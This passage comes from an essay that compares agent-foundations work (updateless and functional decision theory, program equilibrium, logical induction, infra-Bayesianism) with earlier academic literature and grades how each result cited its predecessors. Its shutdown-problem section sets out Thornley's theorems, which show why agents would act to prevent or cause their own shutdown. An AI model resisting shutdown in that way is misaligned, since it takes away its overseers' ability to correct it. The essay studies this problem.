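Another concerns a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would choose not to change how it makes decisions. The answer depends on which problems the agent might face. If somebody fined every agent whose code contained the letters "UDT", even an agent that followed a perfect version of the theory would benefit from rewriting itself. Demski therefore defined "fair" problems, which reward or punish an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He proved that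 in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. He also gave conditions under which that expectation would be correct.

In his own abstract, Demski credited Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Critch and Garrabrant, among others. Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher who had written about Cartesian frames with Garrabrant, signed the reviewer abstract. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the framework is less suited to theories in which agents update on what they observe. He explained in *An Alignment Journal* that this limits the framework's use for choosing between those theories and UDT.

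That warning is valuable, and giving it required training in decision theory. But Herrmann mentioned no earlier writer on fairness except Yudkowsky. A reader would not learn from either abstract whether philosophers had already tried to say which decision problems are fair. Herrmann had at most about 500 words, so we can't infer from this what he knew or what he told Demski during the review.

### A journal for alignment research

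The people behind ILIAD's proceedings went on to found a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. It has begun inviting selected authors to submit papers, and its editors plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It is too early to say how well its referees notice results that were already known, but its rules are public.

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal's operations, and a board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. Besides Hadfield-Menell and Kosoy, the board includes Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who works on reinforcement learning, and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. The advisers include Paul Christiano and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who has worked with Caspar Oesterheld on cooperation between programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld's research is weaker evidence that forum ideas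 can get into academic venues, because Tennenholtz had made cooperation between programs part of game theory by 2004.

The rules require authors to cite any earlier published version of the same work and explain what has changed, but they don't require a related-work section. The editors judge papers by whether they are correct, whether they add to our understanding of intelligent systems, and whether at least some alignment researchers should read them now.

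They do not require strict novelty, and they welcome "insightful translational and synthesis work". Someone who noticed that a popular forum result restated a 1980s theorem, and who worked out what the theorem implied for AI, could publish that as a paper. At present, that person can usually expect at most some upvotes on a comment. This rule may bring more old results into the field than a compulsory section would, since Chan found that authors fill such sections without reading what they cite.

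The editors said they chose a journal over a conference partly because they wanted to rely strongly on reviewers from neighboring disciplines, while conferences often draw reviewers from the people who submit papers. Authors can suggest reviewers, but an editor will typically invite no more than one of them. Other researchers can nominate themselves after seeing a paper on the journal's website. The editors are also trying out language models to find reviewers, which is sensible because a model can match a paper with a logician unknown on the forums.

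That logician may have no interest in alignment, so the editors plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. *An Alignment Journal* describes one possible scale, under which a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, double that for an excellent review, and $100 for each week the review was early. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would then earn $600. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, but they could have it donated to charity.

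Academics also have to feel that the journal is meant for them. One reader thought the first announcement was addressed to LessWrong, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". The editors replied that they weren't aiming at LessWrong and just tended to talk that way, and they promised to use more conventional language.

They were at first cautious about philosophy. One of them worried that a new technical journal could lose credibility by also publishing in fields with less objective standards. The journal's current scope includes work that connects alignment with decision theory or moral philosophy. But only a few of the editors' biographies mention either subject, and none of the senior editors appears to be a professional philosopher. The journal will therefore probably need outside referees for such papers.

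### A paper on the shutdown problem, before and after publication

A philosopher could already publish on MIRI's questions in an established journal. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, took up MIRI's question of how to build a capable agent that neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Elliott Thornley was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. A version of the paper is also on LessWrong.

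Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose the chance that somebody presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent interferes to prevent it, and 90% if the agent encourages it. Suppose also that the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. Then the options are worth

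leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

cause: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

The agent interferes to keep the button unpressed because it values that outcome more than being switched off. If it valued being switched off more, it would try to get the button pressed. Only an agent that valued both outcomes equally would have no reason to interfere with the button.

Soares and others had proved results of this kind in 2015 for agents that maximize expected utility, like the agent in the example. Thornley's first theorem covers a wider class of agents and gives the conditions under which they will act on such a preference. His second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. For example, an agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down and making ten paperclips will prefer to carry on if it can make eleven. According to the third theorem, a patient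 agent will give up something now in order to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Thornley's published paper handles prior work well, though it does so in footnotes instead of a separate related-work section. In one footnote he lists 12 papers on the shutdown problem, including Hadfield-Menell's. In another he explains how his theorems differ from MIRI's, and in a third he warns decision theorists that he uses "state" in a different sense from theirs.

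It is harder to say how much of this came from the journal's referees. In the forum version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley also says that his theorems build on MIRI's and are more general. He thanks 19 people for comments, including Soares, Wentworth and several philosophers. He had adapted the paper from a contest entry and was writing mainly for academic philosophers and decision theorists, so he had reason to explain the literature before any referee asked. But he has since updated the post and changed its title, so it may include improvements he made for the journal.

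The abstract is better evidence of a change. In the October 2023 preprint of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley wrote that his theorems "show" that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to manipulate the button, but he changed "show" to "suggest" in the journal version. "Suggest" is more accurate, because a theorem can't establish how often real agents will meet its conditions. He also cut a sentence from the abstract about the trade-off between patience and willingness to be shut down, but kept the point in the introduction.

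The referees may not have prompted even this change in wording. The journal accepted the paper on 8 April 2024. Thornley revised a preprint the next day, and its abstract still contained the word "show". Either he changed the wording after acceptance or he didn't update the preprint's abstract.

Thornley's paper was accepted about five and a half months after the first preprint and appeared online ten weeks later, on 19 June. The total of about eight months is well within the range of four months to two years that Muehlhauser gave in 2011, and is no longer than ILIAD's first proceedings took. However, Thornley may not have submitted the paper on the day he posted the preprint.

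Forum readers also reviewed Thornley's work. One called the second theorem "a pretty well known result" and easy to prove, because an agent with complete and consistent preferences can treat any two options it is indifferent between as the same. The reader named no earlier source that Thornley could cite. Thornley replied that working through the details had first made him think that incomplete preferences might help. An agent with such preferences might have no preference between shutting down and making ten paperclips, and still have none between shutting down and making eleven.

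Another reader suggested making an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its utility according to the chance that someone would press the button. Thornley noted that this resembled an older proposal by Stuart Armstrong and advised the reader to check the idea against the problems that Soares and his co-authors had found in Armstrong's proposal in 2015.

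## Four results compared with the academic work that preceded them

The reader who called Thornley's second theorem well known named no source, so nobody could check the claim. Testing a charge of reinvention requires comparing the newer work with specific older work. That comparison is possible for four of the best-known results in agent foundations: functional decision theory, cooperation between programs that read each other's code, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

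A fair comparison states the question in words that belong to neither side and names the earlier work that came closest. It then asks when the alignment authors cited that work, what difference they claimed, and what was really new. Their treatment of the earlier work gets one of four grades:

- cited and distinguished, if they name it and explain how their own result differs;
- cited without a stated difference, if they only name it;
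- acknowledged later, if they leave it out at first and name it in a later publication;
- not cited.

A derivative result can receive the top grade if its authors say openly where it came from. "By" before a date means an earlier post may contain the same citation.

### Functional decision theory

Philosophers usually use Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, to discuss how you should choose when somebody has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in B only if she expected you to take only B.

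Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what she did:

only B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

It therefore recommends taking only B. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because she has already filled B or left it empty. If the chance that B is full is p, then B alone is worth $1,000,000p and both boxes are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

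The evidential theory does worse in another standard case. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone following the evidential theory would abstain because wanting to smoke is a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining prevents nothing. Someone following the causal theory would smoke.

Functional decision theory recommends taking only B and also smoking. You ask what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different answer. The predictor worked out that answer in advance, so you imagine her prediction changing with it, but the lesion doesn't depend on the answer, so you imagine the cancer staying as it is.

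Yudkowsky and Soares thought the theory's novelty was clearest in a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 afterwards. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether you intend to pay. If dying is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, someone who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while someone who wouldn't pay loses $990,000. Both older theories advise you to keep the money once you arrive, so a driver who can tell that you will follow this advice leaves you behind.

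The idea began on LessWrong. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarized an earlier version in one sentence, which began "Choose as though controlling the logical output". He described that version at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010).

### Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Spohn

Philosophers had been arguing since the 1980s about whether it is rational to carry out a plan that was worth having. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) compares three of their answers on Newcomb's problem.

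David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) holds, in Greene's restatement, that if the best plan at some earlier time included an act, you should perform the act when the time comes. The best plan before the prediction was to take only B, but the best plan after it is to take both. Gauthier didn't say which time counts, so his proposal gives no definite answer.

For Edward McClennen (1990), the time that matters is when a person actually makes a resolution. Someone who knew about the boxes before the prediction and resolved to take only B should stick to that. But someone who first hears of them after the prediction has made no resolution, so under his theory she should take both.

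Christopher Meacham (2010) dropped the requirement that anyone make a resolution. On his theory, you follow the strategy you would have chosen at the start, before seeing any evidence. Greene thought this ran into trouble if strategies are judged by what they cause. A reasoner without any evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. Let q be the probability that it hasn't. With a nearly perfect predictor, planning to take only B gains $1,000,000 with probability q and gives up $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.001. It is hard to see how anyone could assign a value to q. Greene suggested that functional decision theory might solve the problem because it relies on logical relations instead of time and causation.

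Wolfgang Spohn, a causal decision theorist, came to a similar conclusion in a 2012 article, where he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box.

MIRI had credited most of this work by 2015. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein divide updateless decision theory, a close relative of the functional theory, into two ideas. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a plan for every possible observation before taking the actual one into account. They write that this idea "follows in the wake of" Gauthier and that Meacham proposed something similar. The second is to imagine an algorithm's output changing everywhere the algorithm runs. They say that Yudkowsky and Spohn discovered this independently.

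They also use an example to explain why policy selection isn't enough. A researcher steals an AI's original source code and considers releasing a virus. The virus would cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After the theft, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

If the AI judges its options by what they cause, rewriting itself looks useless, because the researcher is studying a copy that the AI can't influence, so it leaves itself as it is and would pay. If it recognizes that the copy reasons exactly as it does, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it rewrites itself. The researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus. The example shows what MIRI's researchers thought they were adding to the work of Gauthier and Meacham.

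The 2017 paper is less helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier among people who explored ideas "reminiscent of" theirs, and describe their own contribution as "a single simple decision rule". But Meacham also had a single rule, with a formula that ranks strategies by their expected value under a person's initial beliefs. The claimed difference therefore doesn't distinguish their theory from Meacham's, which Greene treated as its closest rival. Their reference list includes McClennen only as an editor of someone else's volume, and omits *Morals by Agreement*.

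The Gauthier article they cite is from 1994, after he had changed his mind. According to Greene, Gauthier's later view was that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Paying the driver passes this test, because without the plan you would have died in the desert.

Functional decision theory and Gauthier's later view seem to disagree about one of Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail examples. A blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000. She normally threatens only people who would pay, but there is a 0.09% chance that she threatens someone who wouldn't. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so functional decision theory implies that you should refuse even after the letter arrives. A refuser who gets the letter by mistake loses $1,000,000 but would have lost only $1,000 without the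 policy, so Gauthier's later view seems to imply that they should pay. A paragraph on this case would have shown philosophers what was new in functional decision theory.

### A referee's report and a philosopher's critique

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted the paper to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, recommended that the journal let them resubmit after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

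Schwarz thought that a publishable paper should make a significant point, make it clearly, relate it to the existing literature and support its main claims. He thought this paper made a significant point but fell short on everything else. One of his six complaints was that the theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and that the paper mentions neither. Omitting Gauthier's book is much harder to excuse than omitting Fisher's paper, which was easy to miss. Schwarz himself lists Fisher's paper without a date or journal.

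Perfect references would not have resolved his other complaints. One was that a decision procedure is a mathematical function, so imagining a different output means supposing something mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if the procedure recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They had anticipated the objection, however, and replied that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

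Schwarz also questioned whether followers of functional decision theory do better than followers of causal decision theory. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, someone who can see the million gets $1,000 more by taking both. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If followers of the theory chose not to have children, the man might never have been born. As a follower himself, he therefore has children and ends up worse off than a follower of causal decision theory would.

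One commenter answered that such cases are impossible if the predictions are perfect, because a follower of the causal theory would never find the million in the box. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who are very good but fallible. He conceded that purely selfish followers of the functional theory often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think that was the right test.

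According to Schwarz, the journal's reason for rejecting the paper was not that its authors were outsiders. He thought the paper could probably have been accepted after a few more rounds, and pointed out that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

The philosopher Will MacAskill took the argument to the Alignment Forum in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. His best-known case has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. MacAskill thought that under any acceptable theory,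 you should pick the better outcome when you know for certain what each option will bring.

Abram Demski replied that one should judge a policy as someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes would. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of 10²⁴ cases. On average, that policy is better unless avoiding death by fire is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill had already objected to judging by earlier beliefs, arguing that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should obviously order the hummus. Demski answered that the best policy judged from the start is to order whichever you turn out to prefer, so the theory gives the same answer.

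Another commenter thought a version of the bomb case does work. In it, the predictor makes her prediction by simulating you. If the simulated person also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would avoid the bomb, reasoning that the choice matters to them only if they are real, since a simulation is about to end anyway. Updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because it makes an agent care about its copies as much as itself. The commenter considered this a possible problem for people but not for AI systems, whose designers needn't make them selfish in that way.

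MacAskill also pointed out that most predictors don't run anything like your decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The functional theory would then apparently treat the connection as a mere statistical link, like the lesion, and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested accepting that result, but MacAskill thought the theory would then lose much of its appeal.

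MacAskill also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were comparing answers to different questions. Causal and evidential decision theory are about which act is right, but Yudkowsky and Soares often seemed to be asking which decision procedure is best to have. One can say that betraying your partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act and that a cooperative person is still the right sort of person to be. Gauthier had linked the two questions in his book by arguing that acts are rational if they come from a rational disposition. If Yudkowsky and Soares had compared their theory with Gauthier's, they would have had to say whether they accepted this link, and MacAskill would have had a clearer position to criticize.

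### Programs that read each other's code

Can two selfish players cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if each submits a program that reads the other program's code before moving? Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 each, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. The economist Preston McAfee had this idea in 1984, and other academics reinvented it, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in a book in 1998. In 2004 Tennenholtz gave the idea a general definition, program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz together with the papers from MIRI.

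*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows the weakness of the simple program by making an irrelevant change to a copy of its code, such as adding a comment. The original program then defects against the copy, although the two behave identically in every other way. Programs written by two people who had never met would therefore have almost no chance of cooperating.

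Researchers at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 found a way around this, and LaVictoire and others published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, they seem stuck, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate. Löb proved that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The same theorem had been an obstacle when MIRI wanted a machine to trust its own proofs.

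Let A and B be two FairBots that different people wrote in different styles but that use the same proof system. Let P be the statement that A and B cooperate with each other. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates with A, and A will find it and cooperate.
2. In the same way, B will find a proof that A cooperates, and B will cooperate too. So P is true.
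3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument doesn't require A and B to have the same code. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate, so it never ends up with 0. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3. It also needs unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch's paper extends the theorem to programs that stop searching after a fixed amount of work.

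The 2014 paper credits earlier work well. Its subtitle uses Tennenholtz's term, and its references include his article, Howard's, and others on computability in game theory. The word "robust" in the title indicates the main difference from that work, which Critch later explained with the example of the added comment. The authors thanked the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and readers of a preprint on LessWrong, among others, so both he and the forum had seen the paper before publication. The result is now a standard example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation in an appendix as a case of program equilibrium.

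### Logical induction

What probabilities should a reasoner with limited time give to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted? I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued that a person's probabilities can rightly change through thinking alone, as when a chess player analyzes a position. Ian Hacking (1967) pointed out that someone can know two facts and still not know what follows from them, because she has never put them together. Haim Gaifman (2004) required a reasoner's probabilities to be consistent only within a limited set of sentences, so that she needn't have worked out everything else.

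In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imagined market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share today. Their criterion is that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and can lose only a limited amount should be able to make unlimited profits over time. A strategy is efficient if a computer can run it in polynomial time, which roughly rules out calculations that become impractically slow as the days go by.

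Suppose the market prices a statement and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and owe $1, because exactly one will pay out. If she can repeat this forever, she makes unlimited profits without risk. The two prices must therefore eventually add up to $1.

The same reasoning applies to digits of π that nobody has had time to calculate. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" keep selling for 50 cents. A trader who sells one share for each new digit will owe $1 on about a tenth of them, so she earns about 40 cents a share. She can limit her losses by waiting for old bets to be settled before she makes new ones. To end her profits, the price has to fall to about 10 cents, and it should stay there unless some efficient method can pick out the 7s.

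The limit on losses is needed to rule out gamblers who double their bet after every loss. The limit on computing time lets a reasoner be uncertain about mathematics. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to defend the ordinary rules of probability, arguing that anyone who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. But a bookmaker who knew every digit of π could also exploit anyone who gave each possible value of a digit a one-in-ten chance. "Logical Induction" therefore protects the reasoner only against bettors whose computing time is limited.

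The full version of *Logical Induction* (2016) also describes how the reasoner gradually learns which statements are true. On day n, for example, it might learn every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The goal was for the reasoner to give high probabilities to provable conjectures well before anyone finds their proofs, and low probabilities to conjectures that will turn out to be false.

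The new part is a single condition on how all of a reasoner's beliefs develop over time, and an algorithm that satisfies it. Good described changes in belief over time, while Hacking and Gaifman relaxed the rules that beliefs must satisfy at a given moment. None of them had a criterion that forces the price for the digits of π toward 10 cents. However, the criterion only constrains the long run, so the price on any particular day could still be silly. Gaifman's approach is more informative about whether the beliefs someone holds today are consistent with each other.

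MIRI's 2017 conference paper cites Hacking, though its abstract describes the paper's contribution without mentioning any predecessor. Yudkowsky and Soares cited Gaifman the same year, but only in a list of six works on uncertainty about logic, and without any comparison. MIRI's treatment of earlier work therefore deserves at least the grade "cited without a stated difference", and a higher one wherever its researchers explained how they had gone beyond Hacking.

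### Infra-Bayesianism

Daniel Ellsberg gave economists a famous example of choosing when you can't reasonably settle on a single probability. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

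No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences. The first implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) showed how to make sense of them with a set C of possible probabilities. For each option, you find the member of C that makes it look worst, and then you choose the option whose worst case is best:

choose the a that maximizes min E_p[U(a)] over all p in C.

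Red is worth $33.33 whatever the proportion, while black could be worth nothing. "Black or yellow" is worth $66.67, while "red or yellow" could be worth only $33.33. The rule therefore gives the choice most people make in both cases. Peter Walley's book on imprecise probability (1991) developed a general theory of statistics in which a person may have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it.

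Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism on the Alignment Forum in 2020 to address how an AI could learn about a world much bigger than itself. A standard Bayesian learner works with a list of complete descriptions of the world and does well if the true one is on the list. No real machine can store a complete description of a world that contains the machine. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions, which can represent a partial theory such as "every second digit in this sequence is 0, and the others could be anything". The machine can then rely on the digits the theory predicts and plan for the worst case on the others.

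So the basic rule for choosing was over thirty years old. Kosoy and Appel had to add a way to learn, which is harder than it looks. In the urn example, you might bet on "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball, tells you it isn't yellow, and offers to let you switch to "red or yellow". The chance of black could now be anything from 0 to two thirds, while the chance of red is at least one third. If you judge by the worst case, you should switch, even though you preferred the other bet before the draw and knew you might hear this.

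An infra-Bayesian learner avoids such reversals by keeping track of what it would have received in the cases it has since ruled out. This resembles policy selection in decision theory. Economists had long known about these reversals and had proposed their own fixes, so their work on updating is a better comparison for this part of the theory than Gilboa and Schmeidler's original rule.

Kosoy has since published on the subject in academic venues. She wrote *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) as a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, with support from MIRI among others. A bandit problem models a gambler who must find out by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. Each machine usually has a fixed chance of paying, but in Kosoy's version a machine may have a range of chances, and an opponent picks from that range on every round.

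Suppose one machine pays $1 with a fixed probability of 40%, and another pays $1 with a probability that the opponent can set anywhere from 30% to 90%. A gambler who knew this could guarantee an average of 40 cents a round by staying with the first machine, since the second could average as little as 30 cents. Kosoy asks how quickly a gambler who doesn't know the ranges can learn to do nearly as well.

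Her thesis advisor was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a leading machine-learning theorist, and she thanked him in particular for stressing that the work needed examples. The thesis became an article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and her paper "Ambiguous online learning" appeared in conference proceedings in 2026.

These publications have made the connection to older work much easier to see. Walley's field has "imprecise" in its name, so a statistician can recognize the topic from the title, which nobody could do with "infra-Bayesianism". *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Kosoy's article, two of her forum posts and *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, a book on sets of probabilities by the philosopher Isaac Levi, so a reader who knows any one of these can now find the others.

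Kosoy had therefore acknowledged the field by 2024. A title doesn't explain how her theory differs from Walley's or from Gilboa and Schmeidler's, so the lowest grade that fits is "acknowledged later". The work would deserve a higher grade if the 2020 forum posts already made that comparison.

### The four results side by side

Functional decision theory takes up three rows, because MIRI's authors treated its predecessors differently from one paper to the next.

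| Result | Closest earlier work | Cited | Difference the authors claimed | What was new | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory, in Soares and Fallenstein | Gauthier's 1994 article, Meacham | By 2015 | Choosing a policy isn't enough if the agent ignores copies of its own reasoning | Combining policy selection with logical dependence | Cited and distinguished |
| Functional decision theory, in Yudkowsky and Soares | Gauthier's 1994 article, Meacham, Spohn | 2017 | "A single simple decision rule", which Meacham also had | A rule that doesn't depend on when the prediction happened | Cited without a stated difference |
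| Functional decision theory, in Yudkowsky and Soares | Gauthier's 1986 book, McClennen | No | None | A rule that works without an actual resolution | Not cited |
| Cooperation between programs | Howard, Tennenholtz | By 2014 | Cooperation survives changes to the code | Cooperation by proof | Cited and distinguished |
| Logical induction | Hacking, Gaifman | By 2017 | One criterion implies many good properties | A condition on beliefs over time, and an algorithm that meets it | At least cited without a stated difference |
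| Infra-Bayesianism | Walley, Gilboa and Schmeidler | Their field, by 2024 | Treats lasting uncertainty as a game against an opponent | Learning with sets of probabilities | At least acknowledged later |

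## Does asking different questions excuse thin citation?

Yudkowsky and Soares left Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and McClennen's theory of resolutions out of their paper on functional decision theory. A defender could say that readers lost little, because Gauthier and McClennen were asking how a person should act, while MIRI was asking how to build a machine. If this defense works, it would also excuse many gaps in MIRI's coverage of logic, economics and computer science.

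### Who has made the defense

Soares came close to this argument in 2016, in his reply to reviewers hired by Open Philanthropy. He wrote that MIRI expected to achieve more by working on questions that "aren't a natural fit for established methods and subfields in CS". He hoped that some deep problems would prove to be not especially hard, just badly suited to the usual methods, and he called this "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He added that such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia", which was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them.

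One of Soares's examples came from decision theory. Computer scientists draw causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. MIRI used the same diagrams for connections that aren't causal, such as the one between your choice and an earlier prediction of it. Soares called this a strange way to approach a philosophical subject, but thought it had helped MIRI find a simple rule that does well in both Newcomb's problem and cases like the smoking lesion.

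Soares also explained why MIRI did not work on some good questions. An adviser to Open Philanthropy had recommended research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but thought machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it without MIRI's help.

This is a sensible way to choose problems, and Soares did not claim that it freed MIRI from reading or citing anyone. It gives MIRI a reason to read more, because a researcher who wants to work on neglected problems has to know what others have done.

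Soares came closer to excusing an omission when he discussed "Asymptotic Convergence", the paper on predictions whose results arrive late. Before the reviews, he predicted that people would complain that it didn't use the standard simplifications from online learning. He said MIRI cared about the solution "for very different reasons from the standard reasons", so most of those simplifications would turn the problem into one MIRI wasn't trying to solve. He may well have been right about that, but an adviser who had read the whole paper then made much the same complaint, and couldn't tell how far the authors had needed an unusual approach and how far they simply didn't know the literature.

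People have made this defense more openly about decision theory. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI but spoke only for himself, told EA Forum readers that he had read Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticisms of functional decision theory and found them unpersuasive. He guessed that academics are less interested in writing down a theory that "would have good outcomes if I created an intelligent agent which used it". He reported that Paul Christiano thought the two sides mostly disagreed about which questions decision theory should answer.

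Yet in the same answer Shlegeris guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing work by Fisher and Gauthier were "completely legitimate". He believed the questions were different but didn't think this excused the omission.

Another participant in that discussion gave the fullest version of this argument. The participant was sympathetic to causal decision theory, and so wasn't defending MIRI's alternative. They distinguished between what makes a decision rational and what sort of algorithm it would be rational to build into an AI system. They argued that the rival theories of rationality mostly agree about the algorithm, since even a causal decision theorist would not usually build a machine that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Engaging with academic decision theory was therefore probably "not very pressing" for AI safety researchers. The participant added that if no theory of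 rationality is correct, researchers have even less reason to read the literature, because philosophers would be arguing over a question without an answer.

A participant who did accept MIRI's theory rejected this excuse. This person wrote that what makes a decision good inside an AI and what makes it good inside a brain "aren't orthogonal questions, or even all that different", much as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The participant saw MIRI's work as part of an existing academic tradition that includes Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, and thought the paper on functional decision theory explained its relation to earlier work poorly because its authors didn't know the philosophical literature well.

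### The argument in steps

Written out, the defense is:

1. Academics and alignment theorists ask different questions.
2. An answer to one question need not answer another.
3. So academic results do not settle the alignment question.
4. So alignment theorists need not survey those results.

In decision theory, the question of which program to build is closer than it looks to the question of what makes a decision rational, even though an answer to one need not answer the other. Choosing a program is itself a decision, and an engineer needs some view of what makes decisions rational in order to make it.

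Suppose two identical robots will play a Prisoner's Dilemma on Thursday. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In one version, only one robot exists on Tuesday. It follows causal decision theory and may rewrite its own decision rule. Somebody copies it on Wednesday. Because its new rule will cause both robots' behavior, it adopts a rule that cooperates with copies, and each robot gets 2.

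In the other version, somebody makes the copy on Monday, and on Tuesday each robot rewrites itself. Neither robot's rewriting affects the other's, so causal decision theory recommends a rule that defects, and each gets 1. Updateless decision theory recommends cooperating in both versions. An engineer who accepts the causal theory could therefore end up with a different design from one who doesn't, and the philosophers' dispute is about which of them is right.

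Even if the questions really are separate and no academic result settles the alignment question, that doesn't justify alignment theorists in skipping those results, because a result can be useful without settling anything. Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955 to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence that asserts its own provability. He wasn't thinking about cooperation between selfish programs, but MIRI's researchers needed his theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. They might never have come across it if they had read only the people who shared their question.

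Soares gave a similar reason for MIRI's heavy use of logic. MIRI chose logical sentences mainly because logicians had already built a large body of theory for representing and manipulating them. He didn't expect advanced AI systems to be based on logic.

The claim that academics ask different questions also needs evidence, because it is about what academics have written. Defenders have to read some of that work before they can use the claim as a reason not to read more. A little reading may be enough, but without any, they are only guessing.

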